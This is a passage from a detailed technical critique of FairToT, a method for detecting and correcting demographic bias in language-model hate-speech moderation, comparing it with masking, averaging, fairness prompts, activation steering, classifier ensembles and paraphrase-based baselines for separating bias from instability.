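To choose the cap and the trigger, Ren and colleagues tried five values of each with GPT-3.5-Turbo on Latent Hatred and measured SFV and EFD after correction. They picked the values that gave the lowest EFD.

| Cap | EFD | Trigger | EFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0327 | 0.25 | 0.0324 |
| 0.20 | 0.0241 | 0.30 | 0.0265 |
| 0.25 (chosen) | 0.0224 | 0.35 (chosen) | 0.0195 |
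| 0.30 | 0.0291 | 0.40 | 0.0295 |
| 0.35 | 0.0362 | 0.45 | 0.0239 |

SFV was 0.000069 at all ten settings, which is the variance of the offsets −0.01, 0, +0.01 and −0.01 that the corrective prompt tells the model to add to otherwise equal scores for four groups. This match implies that virtually every sentence in the average had been corrected. If one sentence in a hundred had kept a variance of 0.05, the average would have been about seven times higher. Either every setting flagged every sentence, or the averages include only flagged sentences. Either way, the study can't show which threshold best separates risky messages from safe ones.

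The differences in EFD are hard to interpret too. The two chosen rows seem to describe the same configuration, a cap of 0.25 with a trigger of 0.35, but their values are 0.0224 and 0.0195. The paper's temperature study gives 0.0258 for what looks like the same setup. If EFD can vary by 0.006 when no setting changes, the advantage of less than 0.002 for a 0.25 cap over a 0.20 cap means little. At the higher triggers, EFD rises and then falls, which also looks more like noise than an optimum.

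The paper's explanation is backwards. It attributes missed high-variance cases to low triggers and overcorrection to high ones, but a lower trigger fires more often.

Ren and colleagues also removed each part of the risk score in turn. Without the sentence-level term, SFV on Latent Hatred was 0.113, about the same as with no correction. That fits the formula in the main text, because half of an entity-level variance around 0.14 can never reach 0.35, but it doesn't fit the appendix's version, which would have reassessed every sentence. Without the entity-level term, SFV was 0.193, above the uncorrected range of 0.112 to 0.120. Dropping this term can leave more sentences uncorrected, but that alone shouldn't push the average above its uncorrected level, so the two results probably come from different selections of sentences. Ren and colleagues take both removals as evidence that each indicator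 is essential, but the entity-level result is too hard to explain to support that conclusion.

### The missing accuracy figures

The paper doesn't report precision, recall or AUROC for its flag. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen at-risk message gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Ren and colleagues explain that they don't use accuracy or AUROC because all their test samples are implicit hate and they aim to measure consistency. That is a fair reason not to report how well the model classifies hate speech, but the paper still needs to test whether the flag picks the right messages.

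Using only hateful posts also leaves out harmless posts that mention a group, which a platform would have to check too. Hartmann and colleagues found that swaps tend to move scores more in harmless sentences, so the flag may behave quite differently on ordinary posts.

The sentence-level variance is calculated from the scores of swapped copies, so checking the flag against gaps between those same scores would prove very little. A better test could use group names that weren't on the list, or people who judge whether each decision was wrong. If a flag doesn't use swapped copies, they can serve as the standard for checking it. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) did this for hate speech detection in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They compared how heavily a model relied on identity words with how much its score changed when they swapped those words.

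### What detection costs

For each message, FairToT calls the model once for every group name and once for the template, so four groups require five calls and a list of 125 would require 126. It makes all of these calls before determining whether the message needs correction.

The template call has no effect on the sentence-level variance. A platform could therefore drop the entity-level term, set a threshold directly on $S_n$, and skip that call without losing information about which messages are at risk.

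The detection prompt also asks about implicit hate in general and doesn't include the platform's policy. The platform's moderation decision is therefore a separate call, and the variance describes the model's answers to a somewhat different question. Putting the policy into the detection prompt would fix this. If the message's own group were on the list, that group's score could also serve as the moderation decision.

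The paper calls the extra token use modest, but it compares versions of FairToT with and without parts of its prompts, not FairToT with the single ordinary moderation call that a platform would otherwise pay for. In practice, the total cost would depend heavily on how many messages contain a group name, because the system has nothing to replace in the others. For the same reason, it wouldn't check a message that signals its author's group only through dialect.

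### Earlier checks at run time

Ren and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their work is the first to examine when to invoke fairness correction while a language model is in use. Ren and Li's project page, also titled *When to Invoke* (2026), limits the claim to implicit hate speech. The narrower claim may well be right, but the broader one doesn't account for several earlier systems, some of which had better-tested flags.

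*BiasRV* (Yang, Asyrofi and Lo, 2021) presents a tool that checks for gender bias in sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. When a text contains a person's name, the tool generates 30 copies with male names and 30 with female names, adjusting the pronouns to match. It raises an alarm if the shares of copies rated positive differ by more than 10 percentage points between the genders. One film review was rated positive when any of 30 male names replaced "Dee Snider" and negative when any of 30 female names did. FairToT has only one word for each group, whereas BiasRV uses many names for each gender, so a reaction to one unusual name can't set off its alarm.

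To save time, BiasRV first tries at most four copies per gender and stops if they all get the same rating. On film reviews, this cut the time spent analysing copies by 74 percent but missed 6.7 percent of the cases the full check would have found. The tool flagged only 15 of the 3,042 reviews for which it could make copies, so the missed 6.7 percent is probably a single review. The shortcut would suit FairToT less well because, if a model mistreats one group out of twenty, a random sample of four names has only a 20 percent chance of including that group.

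Yang, Jain and colleagues, in *BiasHeal*, used this alarm to decide when to correct a prediction, which is the question in FairToT's title. They also found that flagged predictions on film reviews were less reliable. The sentiment model was right on 66 percent of the 145 flagged texts and 93 percent of the 6,387 others. Gender may not have caused the errors, since texts near the boundary between positive and negative are both easy to flip and easy to get wrong. FairToT has no comparable result on the reliability of the predictions it flags.

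Two systems from 2025 did the same for language models, though neither handled moderation. In *FairSteer* (2025), Li, Fan and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect bias from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. Their system intervenes only when the classifier detects bias. The classifier was more than 87 percent accurate at the final layer of all six models they tested, on held-out examples from the datasets it was trained on. It requires no extra model calls, but it needs labelled training data and access to the model's internals, which companies don't usually offer with commercial models.

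*FACTER* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2025), which studies product and film recommendations, sets its threshold in a more principled way. It uses conformal calibration, which ranks the scores of past cases and places the threshold so that only a chosen share of similar new cases should exceed it. With 999 past cases and a target of 10 percent, the threshold is the 900th-lowest score. A platform could apply the same method to the sentence-level variance, replacing the fixed 0.35 with a threshold based on how many messages it has the capacity to reassess. Calibration controls only the number of alarms, so the platform would still need to test whether the flagged decisions are unfair. The guarantee also depends on new messages resembling the old ones.

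Other monitors work without swapped copies. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that stores past inputs with their decisions and raises an alarm when a new input closely resembles an earlier one but gets a different result. It also returns the conflicting earlier cases, which a human reviewer could examine. Each check takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds and requires no additional calls to the monitored model. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues did not design the monitor for moderation, where it would work best on slogans and copied posts that users adapt to different targets. The archive may contain nothing similar to a one-off message about a single group.

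*Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a check that needs one additional call, or more if it finds a problem. A second model judges each answer against 15 ethical guidelines, and a third rewrites the answer only if the judge finds a violation. To keep it independent, the judge is given neither the user's request nor the earlier conversation. This can work for a written answer that contains a stereotype. It would be little use for a moderation label, because the judge cannot tell from the word "hateful" whether the model would have chosen a different label if the post had named another group.

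## Correcting flagged decisions without retraining

When FairToT flags a message, it sends the language model a second prompt containing a version of the message for each group name, and the model scores all the versions together. Ren and colleagues present the nearly equal scores that result as an improvement in fairness, but their prompt specifies how much the scores should vary, to two decimal places, so the result mostly shows that the model followed instructions. Some other corrections that leave the moderation model unchanged have better evidence.

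### FairToT's second assessment

The prompt asks the model to act as a "fairness auditor" and work in three stages. First, the model checks that the versions of the message are identical except for the group name, and looks for harmful cues that don't depend on that name. It then judges from those cues alone how likely the message is to be implicit hate, and explains why the same probability should apply to every version. Finally, it assigns the versions probabilities that differ by at most 0.02.

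The prompt starts with a check that the versions are identical except for the group name. This check can hardly fail, because FairToT made the versions by changing only that name. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" would pass, even though the change alters the meaning. The prompt has no instructions for a failed check, and it requires reasons in favour of equal scores regardless.

In the paper's illustration, the correction changes the score from 0.88 to 0.72 for the version about Black people, from 0.69 to 0.71 for the one about white people, and from 0.82 to 0.73 for the one about immigrants. A platform that removes messages scoring 0.80 or above would now keep up the versions about Black people and immigrants, while one that removes messages at 0.70 or above would now take down the version about white people. The new scores are all below the old average of 0.80, and nothing in the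 paper establishes that 0.72 is a better estimate.

### Results on three datasets

Besides Latent Hatred and ToxiGen, Ren and colleagues tested the correction on a collection of tweets they call Offensive Slang. They ran both language models in seven configurations named after smaller classifiers such as BERT. The paper doesn't explain how the classifier and the language model work together. These are the results for one configuration:

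| Model | Dataset | Sentence-level variance, before → after | Entity-level variance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Latent Hatred | 0.113 → 0.000114 | 0.142 → 0.025 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Offensive Slang | 0.079 → 0.000070 | 0.212 → 0.017 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | ToxiGen | 0.028 → 0.000072 | 0.189 → 0.022 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Latent Hatred | 0.077 → 0.000067 | 0.129 → 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Offensive Slang | 0.040 → 0.000070 | 0.106 → 0.029 |
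| Llama-3.1-8B | ToxiGen | 0.043 → 0.000067 | 0.137 → 0.019 |

Across all 42 combinations of model, configuration and dataset, the sentence-level variance ended below 0.0002. The entity-level variance fell in 41 of them.

The sentence-level numbers come almost directly from the offsets in the prompt, which are there because identical values would harm the evaluation. For three names, the offsets of −0.01, 0.00 and +0.01 have a variance of

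$$\frac{(-0.01)^2+0^2+0.01^2}{3}\approx 0.000067,$$

and with a fourth name it is 0.000069. Of the 21 results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 20 lie between 0.000066 and 0.000074. A program that ignored the message and always returned 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49 would do just as well.

The offsets also introduce a small difference between groups. With the order used in the paper's appendix (Black people, Jews, Muslims, white people), every message would score 0.02 higher when it named Muslims than when it named Black or white people. If the underlying score and the threshold were both 0.80, the platform would remove the versions about Jews and Muslims and keep the other two. A platform could avoid this by leaving out the offsets.

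### Equal scores and correct scores

Without accuracy figures, nobody can tell whether the equal scores are right. If the model scored all four versions of a hateful post at about 0.10, the sentence-level variance would be as low as if it scored them all at about 0.90, but the platform would miss all four.

The correction may erase differences between messages as well as between groups, judging by figures in the appendix. After correction, each of the four groups has an entity-level variance of exactly 0.002496 over the five posts, which is also the variance of the five template scores (0.88, 0.87, 0.99, 0.85 and 0.87). This would happen if the named version's score were the same for every post, because only the template score would then vary. The match could be a coincidence, but the simplest explanation is that the model returned the same four numbers for all five posts. One high score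 might be right for five hateful posts, but the test included no harmless posts, so we can't tell whether the model judged the content or gave a default answer.

Like the threshold tests, the main results don't reflect selective correction. Under the main-text formula, a typical Latent Hatred sentence has a risk of about 0.30, which is below the trigger, so it should keep its original scores. The formula flags only one post in the appendix, and correcting that post alone would lower the average sentence-level variance from 0.105 to 0.073, but the average reported there is 0.000069.

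Ren and colleagues' ablation study, which removes parts of the system one at a time, conflicts with their main results. In the main table, GPT-3.5-Turbo's entity-level variance after correction is between 0.004 and 0.024 on Offensive Slang and between 0.014 and 0.038 on ToxiGen. In the ablation table, the full system's variance is 0.133 on Offensive Slang and 0.187 on ToxiGen, within the range of the uncorrected values in the main table. Llama's results conflict in the same way. If the ablation table is right, the correction did little to reduce entity-level variance on two of the three datasets.

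The ablations also suggest that the three stages of reasoning contribute little to equalizing the scores. Without them, GPT-3.5-Turbo's sentence-level variance on Latent Hatred was 0.000186, still 99.8 percent below the uncorrected 0.113. The demand for nearly equal scores probably accounts for most of the reduction, although the paper doesn't print the shortened prompt. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, from 0 to 0.5 increased Llama's sentence-level variance on ToxiGen from 0.00007 to 0.0063, as would be expected if the model occasionally broke the rule about the spread of scores.

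### Other ways to correct a decision

The alternatives differ in how much access to the model they require and in whether anyone has tested them on moderation.

| Method | What a platform needs | Evidence on moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the group name | a way to find the name | toxicity classifiers trained on masked text |
| Averaging over swapped copies | scores, and one call per group name | none; tested on income, credit and reoffending data |
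| Fairness instructions | control of the prompt | hate speech detection |
| Community-written context | a collection of explanations | a small study in Bangladesh |
| A small model on top of existing classifiers | their scores, and labelled examples | hate and violence, with accuracy measured |
| Steering activations | the model's internals | none; tested on sentiment and tabular data |

### Masking and averaging

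FairToT's detection step already produces the scores needed for two simpler corrections, masking and averaging. Masking replaces the group name with a placeholder, so the template's score is the masked score. Averaging takes the mean of the scores for all the listed group names. Both give every listed group the same score and require no second prompt.

Take "come together white people or perish", the post that scored 0.05 with its original group name and far higher with the other three. Its masked score is 0.85, and its average is

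$$\frac{0.87+0.95+0.92+0.05}{4}\approx 0.70.$$

A platform that removes messages scoring 0.50 or above would leave the post up based on its original score but remove it based on either corrected score. At a threshold of 0.80, the platform would still remove it with masking but not with averaging, because one very low score pulls the average down. The median, 0.895, stays above the threshold because a single low score has little effect on it.

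Over all five posts in the appendix, the masked scores range from 0.85 to 0.99 and the averages from 0.29 to 0.70. At a threshold of 0.50, masking would catch all five posts and averaging only three. However, the only worked example in FairToT's detection prompt is a template with a score of 0.92, which may lead the model to give any template a high score, including a masked version of a harmless post.

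Garg and colleagues tested masking on a wider range of comments, using a classifier they had trained on masked text. The gap fell to zero for the 35 words on their list but barely changed for other words, from 0.091 without masking to 0.090 with it. An incomplete list can also make some differences worse. "Christian" was not on the list, and with masking, "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16 while the same sentence about Jewish people scored 0.61. The gap between the two sentences grew from 0.24 to 0.45.

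Masking reduced the average difference between groups in the share of harmless comments classified correctly from 0.084 to 0.039, but increased the difference in the share of toxic comments caught from 0.082 to 0.114. It also can't hide clues elsewhere in the sentence. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Jews go to temple", where "temple" still points to a religion after "Jews" is masked.

The form of the placeholder also matters. *COFT* (2026), a method for making a model's step-by-step reasoning fairer, replaces each sensitive word with as many neutral markers as the word has tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). This keeps the rest of the sentence in the same position, so the model's predictions for the original and masked texts are easier to compare. Deleting the word would disrupt the grammar, and swapping it for another demographic term would introduce another group. *COFT*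 needs the sensitive words to be identified beforehand by other means.

For averaging, the best evidence comes from outside text. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, studied classifiers that take a person's group as one of their inputs. Their method runs the classifier once with each of two group values and averages the results:

$$\hat f(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x,0)+f(x,1)\big),$$

where $x$ is everything else known about the person. It needs two calls per case and no access to the model beyond its scores. On standard datasets about income, reoffending and credit, it reduced the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions by up to 38 percent, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original.

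The method removes all direct influence of the group value, so the remaining difference presumably comes from other inputs correlated with it. Similarly, the word "temple" in a post can still indicate a religion.

### Telling the model to be fair

A fairness instruction works with any model that accepts a prompt and, unlike masking and averaging, doesn't need a word to replace. FairToT uses an instruction to judge the message without regard to the group name.

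Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this. They wrote 65 yes-or-no scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan, and made versions with every combination of two genders and four races. They also wrote a version of each scenario that mentioned neither gender nor race, so they could measure how far a model's answer moved from the one it gave when it actually lacked that information. The figures below are average distances in logits, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no".

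| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a redacted version shown in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind answers, but the instructions also reduced some of the average differences between groups. When the conversation included the redacted version, race and gender no longer had a significant effect. A test that measures only differences between groups, as FairToT's does, would count that as a success, even though GPT-4.1's answers were nearly twice as far from the blind answers as before.

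Christian and Mazor had a fresh copy of the model, with no memory of the original scenario, answer a redacted version. When they gave the models a copy's answer to a correctly redacted scenario, the models mostly adopted it, and the significant group differences disappeared. The models were less reliable at doing the redaction themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the requests it wrote to its copy. A moderation system could avoid this by using code to mask demographic details in the message, then sending the masked message to the model in a separate call. The study didn't cover moderation, where removing references to a group can also remove information needed to apply the policy.

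Fairness instructions can also fail in more realistic settings. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) examined hiring decisions, where earlier studies had found that simple anti-bias prompts worked well. Adding details such as a company's culture or a more selective hiring process brought back race and gender differences of up to 12 percent. A moderation prompt with a long policy and a thread of earlier messages is also much more complex than a simple test sentence.

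Wang and colleagues tested two fairness prompts on hate speech detection and, unlike Ren and colleagues, reported accuracy. With these prompts, language models classified 62 to 81 percent of comments correctly, depending on the model and the type of bias studied. BERT, a much smaller classifier trained with swapped copies added to its data, classified 77 to 87 percent correctly. For one type of bias, the language models' accuracy still differed between groups by 18 to 22 percentage points, compared with 14 for BERT. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts because the models are of different kinds, but it shows that accuracy can still differ widely between groups when a fairness prompt is used.

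A platform can also intervene while the model is reasoning. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Wait, am I Being Fair?*, describe a failure they call deductive stereotyping, in which a model applies a statistic about a group to an individual. Their system searches for phrases that steer the model away from this when inserted into its reasoning. The phrases improved results on several fairness benchmarks, and phrases found with small models also worked on larger ones. To use this method, a platform would need a model whose reasoning it can edit.

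### Adding context from the groups concerned

Masking and fairness instructions try to keep the group from affecting the decision, but sometimes the model knows too little about the group to understand why a message is hurtful. For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities, who collected 132 examples of insensitive speech and explained what was wrong with them. Mod-Guide searches this collection for material related to a new message and adds what it finds to GPT-4's prompt. The model needs no retraining, and community members can add or revise explanations at any time.

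Most of the Chakma contributors live in the hills. One post told people who wanted the army to leave the hills that they didn't know what they were talking about. GPT-4 alone identified nothing hateful, hurtful or insensitive in it. With the retrieved explanations, it labeled the post potentially dismissive or condescending, which an expert from the Indigenous community considered more accurate. In another post, both versions of the system detected an offensive term for Indigenous people but missed a sexual insult aimed at Indigenous women.

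In the evaluation, two experts each reviewed responses to only ten posts. The test posts came from the same collection that Mod-Guide searches, so the system could retrieve the explanation written for the post it was judging. That makes the task much easier than moderating a new post. The contributors considered every item in the collection insensitive, so the study can't show whether the added context also leads the model to object to harmless posts.

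### A small model on top

Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, offer the strongest evidence on moderation. The Google-led team fed the scores of three existing classifiers into a small model with roughly a thousand parameters, which produces the final score. This method leaves the existing classifiers unchanged, so it works even if a platform can't inspect their internals, but the small model must be trained on labelled examples.

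To make it fairer, the team trained a baseline and measured its average score for each group, separately for safe and unsafe messages. They then trained it again on data with more examples from the groups it had scored worst. Their main measure, the average variance of scores across swapped copies, is essentially FairToT's sentence-level variance. This variance fell by 66 percent for hate and 62 percent for violence compared with the baseline.

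That drop is much smaller than FairToT's, but here there is evidence that the scores remained useful. On the original test data, a combined measure of precision and recall fell by 1.8 percent for hate and 0.1 percent for violence. On test data with swapped copies, it rose by 13.9 percent for hate and 12.8 percent for violence. The correction lowered the score of a harmless request for advice for someone coming out as gay from 0.50 to 0.02, and raised the score of a request for a threatening letter to a Latino person from 0.11 to 0.94. A platform might have to retrain the small model after a major update to one of the classifiers.

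### Steering activations

A platform that runs a downloadable model can also change the model's activations, the internal numbers that FairSteer uses to detect bias. Researchers often represent a concept, such as a dialect or a gender, as a direction among these numbers. If $a$ is the list of activations at one layer and $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

$$a' = a+(c-a\cdot v)\,v$$

sets the strength of the concept to a chosen value $c$ and leaves the rest of $a$ unchanged. Setting $c$ to zero removes the concept along that direction. The model's trained parameters stay the same.

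*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) finds which layer to change by running the model on an original input and a copy with the group swapped, then repeating the original run with one layer's activations taken from the copy. If the output changes a lot, that layer carries much of the group's influence. Anderson and colleagues argue that this is better evidence than FairSteer had for its directions, which came from the average difference between biased and unbiased activations and may only be correlated with bias. They also caution that a direction can carry unrelated information, so removing it may change more than the group's influence. They tested their method on tabular data.

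Steering could be most useful for dialect, because there is no group name to mask. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses 7,000 sentence pairs in African American and standard English to find a dialect direction in each of six downloadable models. It tests several steering strengths, because stronger steering can reduce bias but also damage the model's language ability. The paper tests steering on sentiment classification, so the effect on moderation is still unknown.

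### Training for consistency

All these methods address a difference that training has already put into the model. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tried to prevent this difference during training and found that a standard method of making models helpful can widen it. In an October 2026 study, they first trained a small Qwen3 model on conversations that didn't refer to people. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and the first learns to produce ones that score well. The answers became more helpful, but the model's treatment of Black and white people, and of women and men, differed more than before, both in yes-or-no decisions and in written advice.

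The scoring model was part of the cause, because it gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. Demir and colleagues tried four remedies, all of which slowed the growth of the differences but didn't stop it. The best one rewrites the answer for one group so that it refers to the other, then scores both answers under the same prompt. Another, which penalises the model for predicting different next words for the two groups, did well on forced choices and poorly on written answers. A moderation label is a forced choice, so this remedy may work better for moderation than it did overall, but the team didn't test it there.

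## Telling a demographic effect from ordinary instability

Swapping a group name changes the wording of a message as well as the group. Language models sometimes change their answers after edits that leave the meaning intact, and a model that samples its answers can change them without any edit. A different decision on the swapped copy is therefore weak evidence that the group mattered. FairToT treats a large enough spread between copies as a sign of bias and has no check for this instability.

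The best methods for separating a demographic effect from ordinary instability come mainly from medical tests. They should carry over to moderation, where a label is also a choice between a few options, but the effects may differ in size.

### A harmless edit of the same size

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should compare every demographic swap with a paraphrase. The study used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed an 8-billion-parameter model's answer in 14.9 percent of them, and rewording one sentence changed it in 14.1 percent. The difference is about seven questions and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrases, the 14.9 percent could have been mistaken for gender bias. The swap changed a 70-billion-parameter model's answer less often, in 7.4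 percent of questions. That was significantly more than the 6.0 percent for rewording (p = 0.04), but rewording alone still accounted for most of the rate.

In causal inference, the effect of a variable is well defined only if every way of setting it gives the same result. A tester can change a patient's gender only through words, and "male", "he" and a man's name may affect the model differently. Each swap is therefore a compound treatment that changes both the group and the wording. In content moderation, replacing "Muslim" with "Zoroastrian" changes the religion and also introduces a much rarer word. A paraphrase can't separate these two changes, but it shows how much the output tends to vary when the meaning stays the same.

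The paraphrase has to match the swap in size, because larger edits cause more flips. On 100 medical cases, raising the share of changed tokens from 5 to 60 percent raised the flip rate from 6 to 14 percent on one question and from 5 to 13 percent on another. Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 write paraphrases that changed the same share of tokens as the swap, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts failed, they used the closest one that changed less than the swap did. In one 58-token post, swapping the gender changes a single token, so the paraphrase also changes one, turning "somewhat intense" into "fairly intense".

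Matching worked for 196 of 200 gender edits, but for only 43 of 196 edits that changed more than a fifth of the text. In moderation, it should therefore be easy when only a group name changes and hard when a post is rewritten in another dialect.

The statistical test compares the two edits message by message. Let $d_i^{\text{swap}}$ be how far the output for message $i$ moves after the swap, and $d_i^{\text{para}}$ how far it moves after the paraphrase. Then

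$$\Delta_i=d_i^{\text{swap}}-d_i^{\text{para}},\qquad t=\frac{\bar\Delta}{s_\Delta/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference, $s_\Delta$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of messages. A large positive $t$ means that swaps move the output more than paraphrases do. Pairing helps because borderline messages tend to move a lot under either edit and clear ones hardly at all, and the subtraction removes much of that variation.

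A flip rate is one number for a whole dataset, so it needs a different test, the bootstrap. The tester draws $n$ messages at random with replacement, keeping each message's swap and paraphrase together, and recalculates both flip rates. The tester repeats this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the swap's flip rate is no higher than the paraphrase's.

### Re-analysing published effects

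Yang and colleagues applied this comparison to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient cases. The original study had concluded that changes in gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. The re-analysis covered two Llama 3.1 models, three triage questions, five measures and four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertainty and adding colourful language. Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant after correction for multiple testing, all of them for colourful language on the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect. With 100 cases, though, the tests could easily have missed a small effect. The smaller model also answered "yes" to one question in 99 cases, which left almost no room for flips.

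DiscrimEval is a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, like those that might arise in a discrimination audit. Yang and colleagues used 70 scenarios and compared 14 demographic descriptions with a white 60-year-old man. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability from 50 to 73 percent. But none of the 14 contrasts differed significantly from the effect of a paraphrase of the same size.

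That result is weaker than it looks because the tests compared only the size of the changes, not their direction. Suppose that naming a Black person raises the log-odds by 1 in every scenario, while paraphrases raise them by 1 in half the scenarios and lower them by 1 in the rest. The changes are equally large, so the tests would detect no difference, even though only the racial description has a consistent effect. Yang and colleagues report the average signed shift for the demographic descriptions but not for the paraphrases, so their results don't rule out such a difference.

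They did test direction on occupational biographies, and there they found a clear effect. Two Qwen3 models had to decide whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. The analysis fitted

$$y_i^{\text{swap}}-y_i^{\text{para}}=\beta d_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $y$ is the log-odds of "professor", $d_i$ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. The data contain equal numbers of men and women, so a general tendency of edits to raise or lower the log-odds cancels out. The estimate of $\beta$ was about −0.5 for both models, far beyond what chance could explain. The paraphrase baseline is therefore not so strict that it hides every demographic effect.

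### Shifts that cause no flip

In the biography test, gender swaps flipped the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. Most of its answers were so confident that a shift of half a unit in log-odds couldn't reverse them. The same shift would matter more near a moderation threshold, since it would lower a score of 0.80 to 0.71. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate of the 8-billion-parameter model was no longer significant, but the shift in its probabilities remained significant.

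One measure that registers such shifts is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $P$ be the model's probabilities for "remove" and "keep" before an edit, $Q$ the probabilities afterwards, and $M$ the average of the two. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k},$$

where $k$ runs over the two labels. The result is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when each version makes a different label certain. Each of the two sums is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can also measure the change from $P$ to $Q$ directly but gives different results in the two directions and has no upper limit.

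Two changes of the same size show how the divergence differs from a flip:

| Probability of "remove" | More likely label | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | stays "remove" | 0.021 |
| 0.55 → 0.45 | changes to "keep" | 0.007 |

The divergence is larger for the change that causes no flip, because the probability of "keep" triples from 0.05 to 0.15. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, divergence reliably detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed. But it has no sign, so it can't show which group the model treats worse.

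To calculate the probability of a flag from a single run, a tester needs access to the model's token probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a moderation benchmark, presents "flag" and "do not flag" as options A and B, reads the model's probabilities for the two letters, and calculates $P(A)/(P(A)+P(B))$. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude models do not provide these probabilities. A tester can instead run such a model repeatedly and use the share of runs that end in a flag, but ten runs can measure that share only in steps of 0.1.

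### Disagreement on an identical input

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's decisions change between runs on identical input. They gave a medical agent 16 invented patient cases ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions. The main model's decisions differed in 8.7 percent of all pairs of runs, which is its instability floor. The other five models' rates ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, with no clear relation to size or vendor.

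The floor also varied between decisions, from 2.2 percent (moving a patient to intensive care) to 17.9 percent (advising caution with a controlled drug). The prompt gave no criteria for the drug decision, so some of the disagreement may reflect different readings of the question. A moderation prompt that uses the word "hate" without defining it could have the same problem.

An average noise floor is a poor guide to a single case. All the disagreement across ten runs came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found a similar pattern when models judged whether software could check a given requirement. Rewording that preserved the meaning flipped Opus's label on 33 percent of borderline items and 5 percent of clear ones, and GPT-4o's on 44 and 7 percent. A borderline post needs its own noise floor, because an average over mostly clear posts will be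 too low.

Setting the temperature to 0 eliminated self-disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. A model hosted by an outside company still disagreed with itself in 2.3 percent of comparisons at that setting. Using the majority decision from five runs reduced the main model's rate of self-disagreement from 8.7 to 5.3 percent.

Moderation models can be very stable across repeated runs. When Hu had five small open models always choose the most likely label, their error rates barely changed between random seeds. A baseline from repeated runs would then be near zero, and every label change after a demographic swap would seem to exceed it, so a paraphrase baseline is still necessary. On MedPerturb, Yang and colleagues found that the effect exceeded the variation between repeated runs in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model,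 but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect beyond paraphrasing. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2.

### A real difference adds only its square

Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out how a real effect changes a flip rate. Suppose a model removes the original post with probability $p$ and the swapped copy with probability $q$, and the tester runs each once. The labels differ if the model removes one and keeps the other:

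$$F=p(1-q)+q(1-p)=p+q-2pq.$$

Two runs of the original differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs of the copy with probability $2q(1-q)$. The average of these two floors is

$$\bar f=p(1-p)+q(1-q)=p+q-p^2-q^2.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$F-\bar f=p^2+q^2-2pq=(p-q)^2.$$

A true difference of $d=p-q$ in the chance of removal thus adds only $d^2$ to the flip rate. If the model removes the original 55 percent of the time and the copy 45 percent of the time, the labels differ in 50.5 percent of pairs, against a floor of 49.5 percent. This ten-point gap raises the flip rate by one point, so a flip rate close to the floor is no evidence that the model treats the groups alike.

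The floor, meaning how often labels differ between repeated runs of the same text, has to be measured on both versions. If the model removes the original 70 percent of the time and the copy 80 percent of the time, their labels differ in 38 percent of pairs. Two runs of the original differ in 42 percent, so a tester who measured the floor only on the original would find a flip rate below the floor, even though the model treats the two versions differently.

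These figures hold only if the model samples its answers. If it always returns its most likely label, a demographic swap that moves a label's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 can flip the decision every time. Results from a test at temperature 0 therefore don't apply to a platform that runs the model at a higher temperature.

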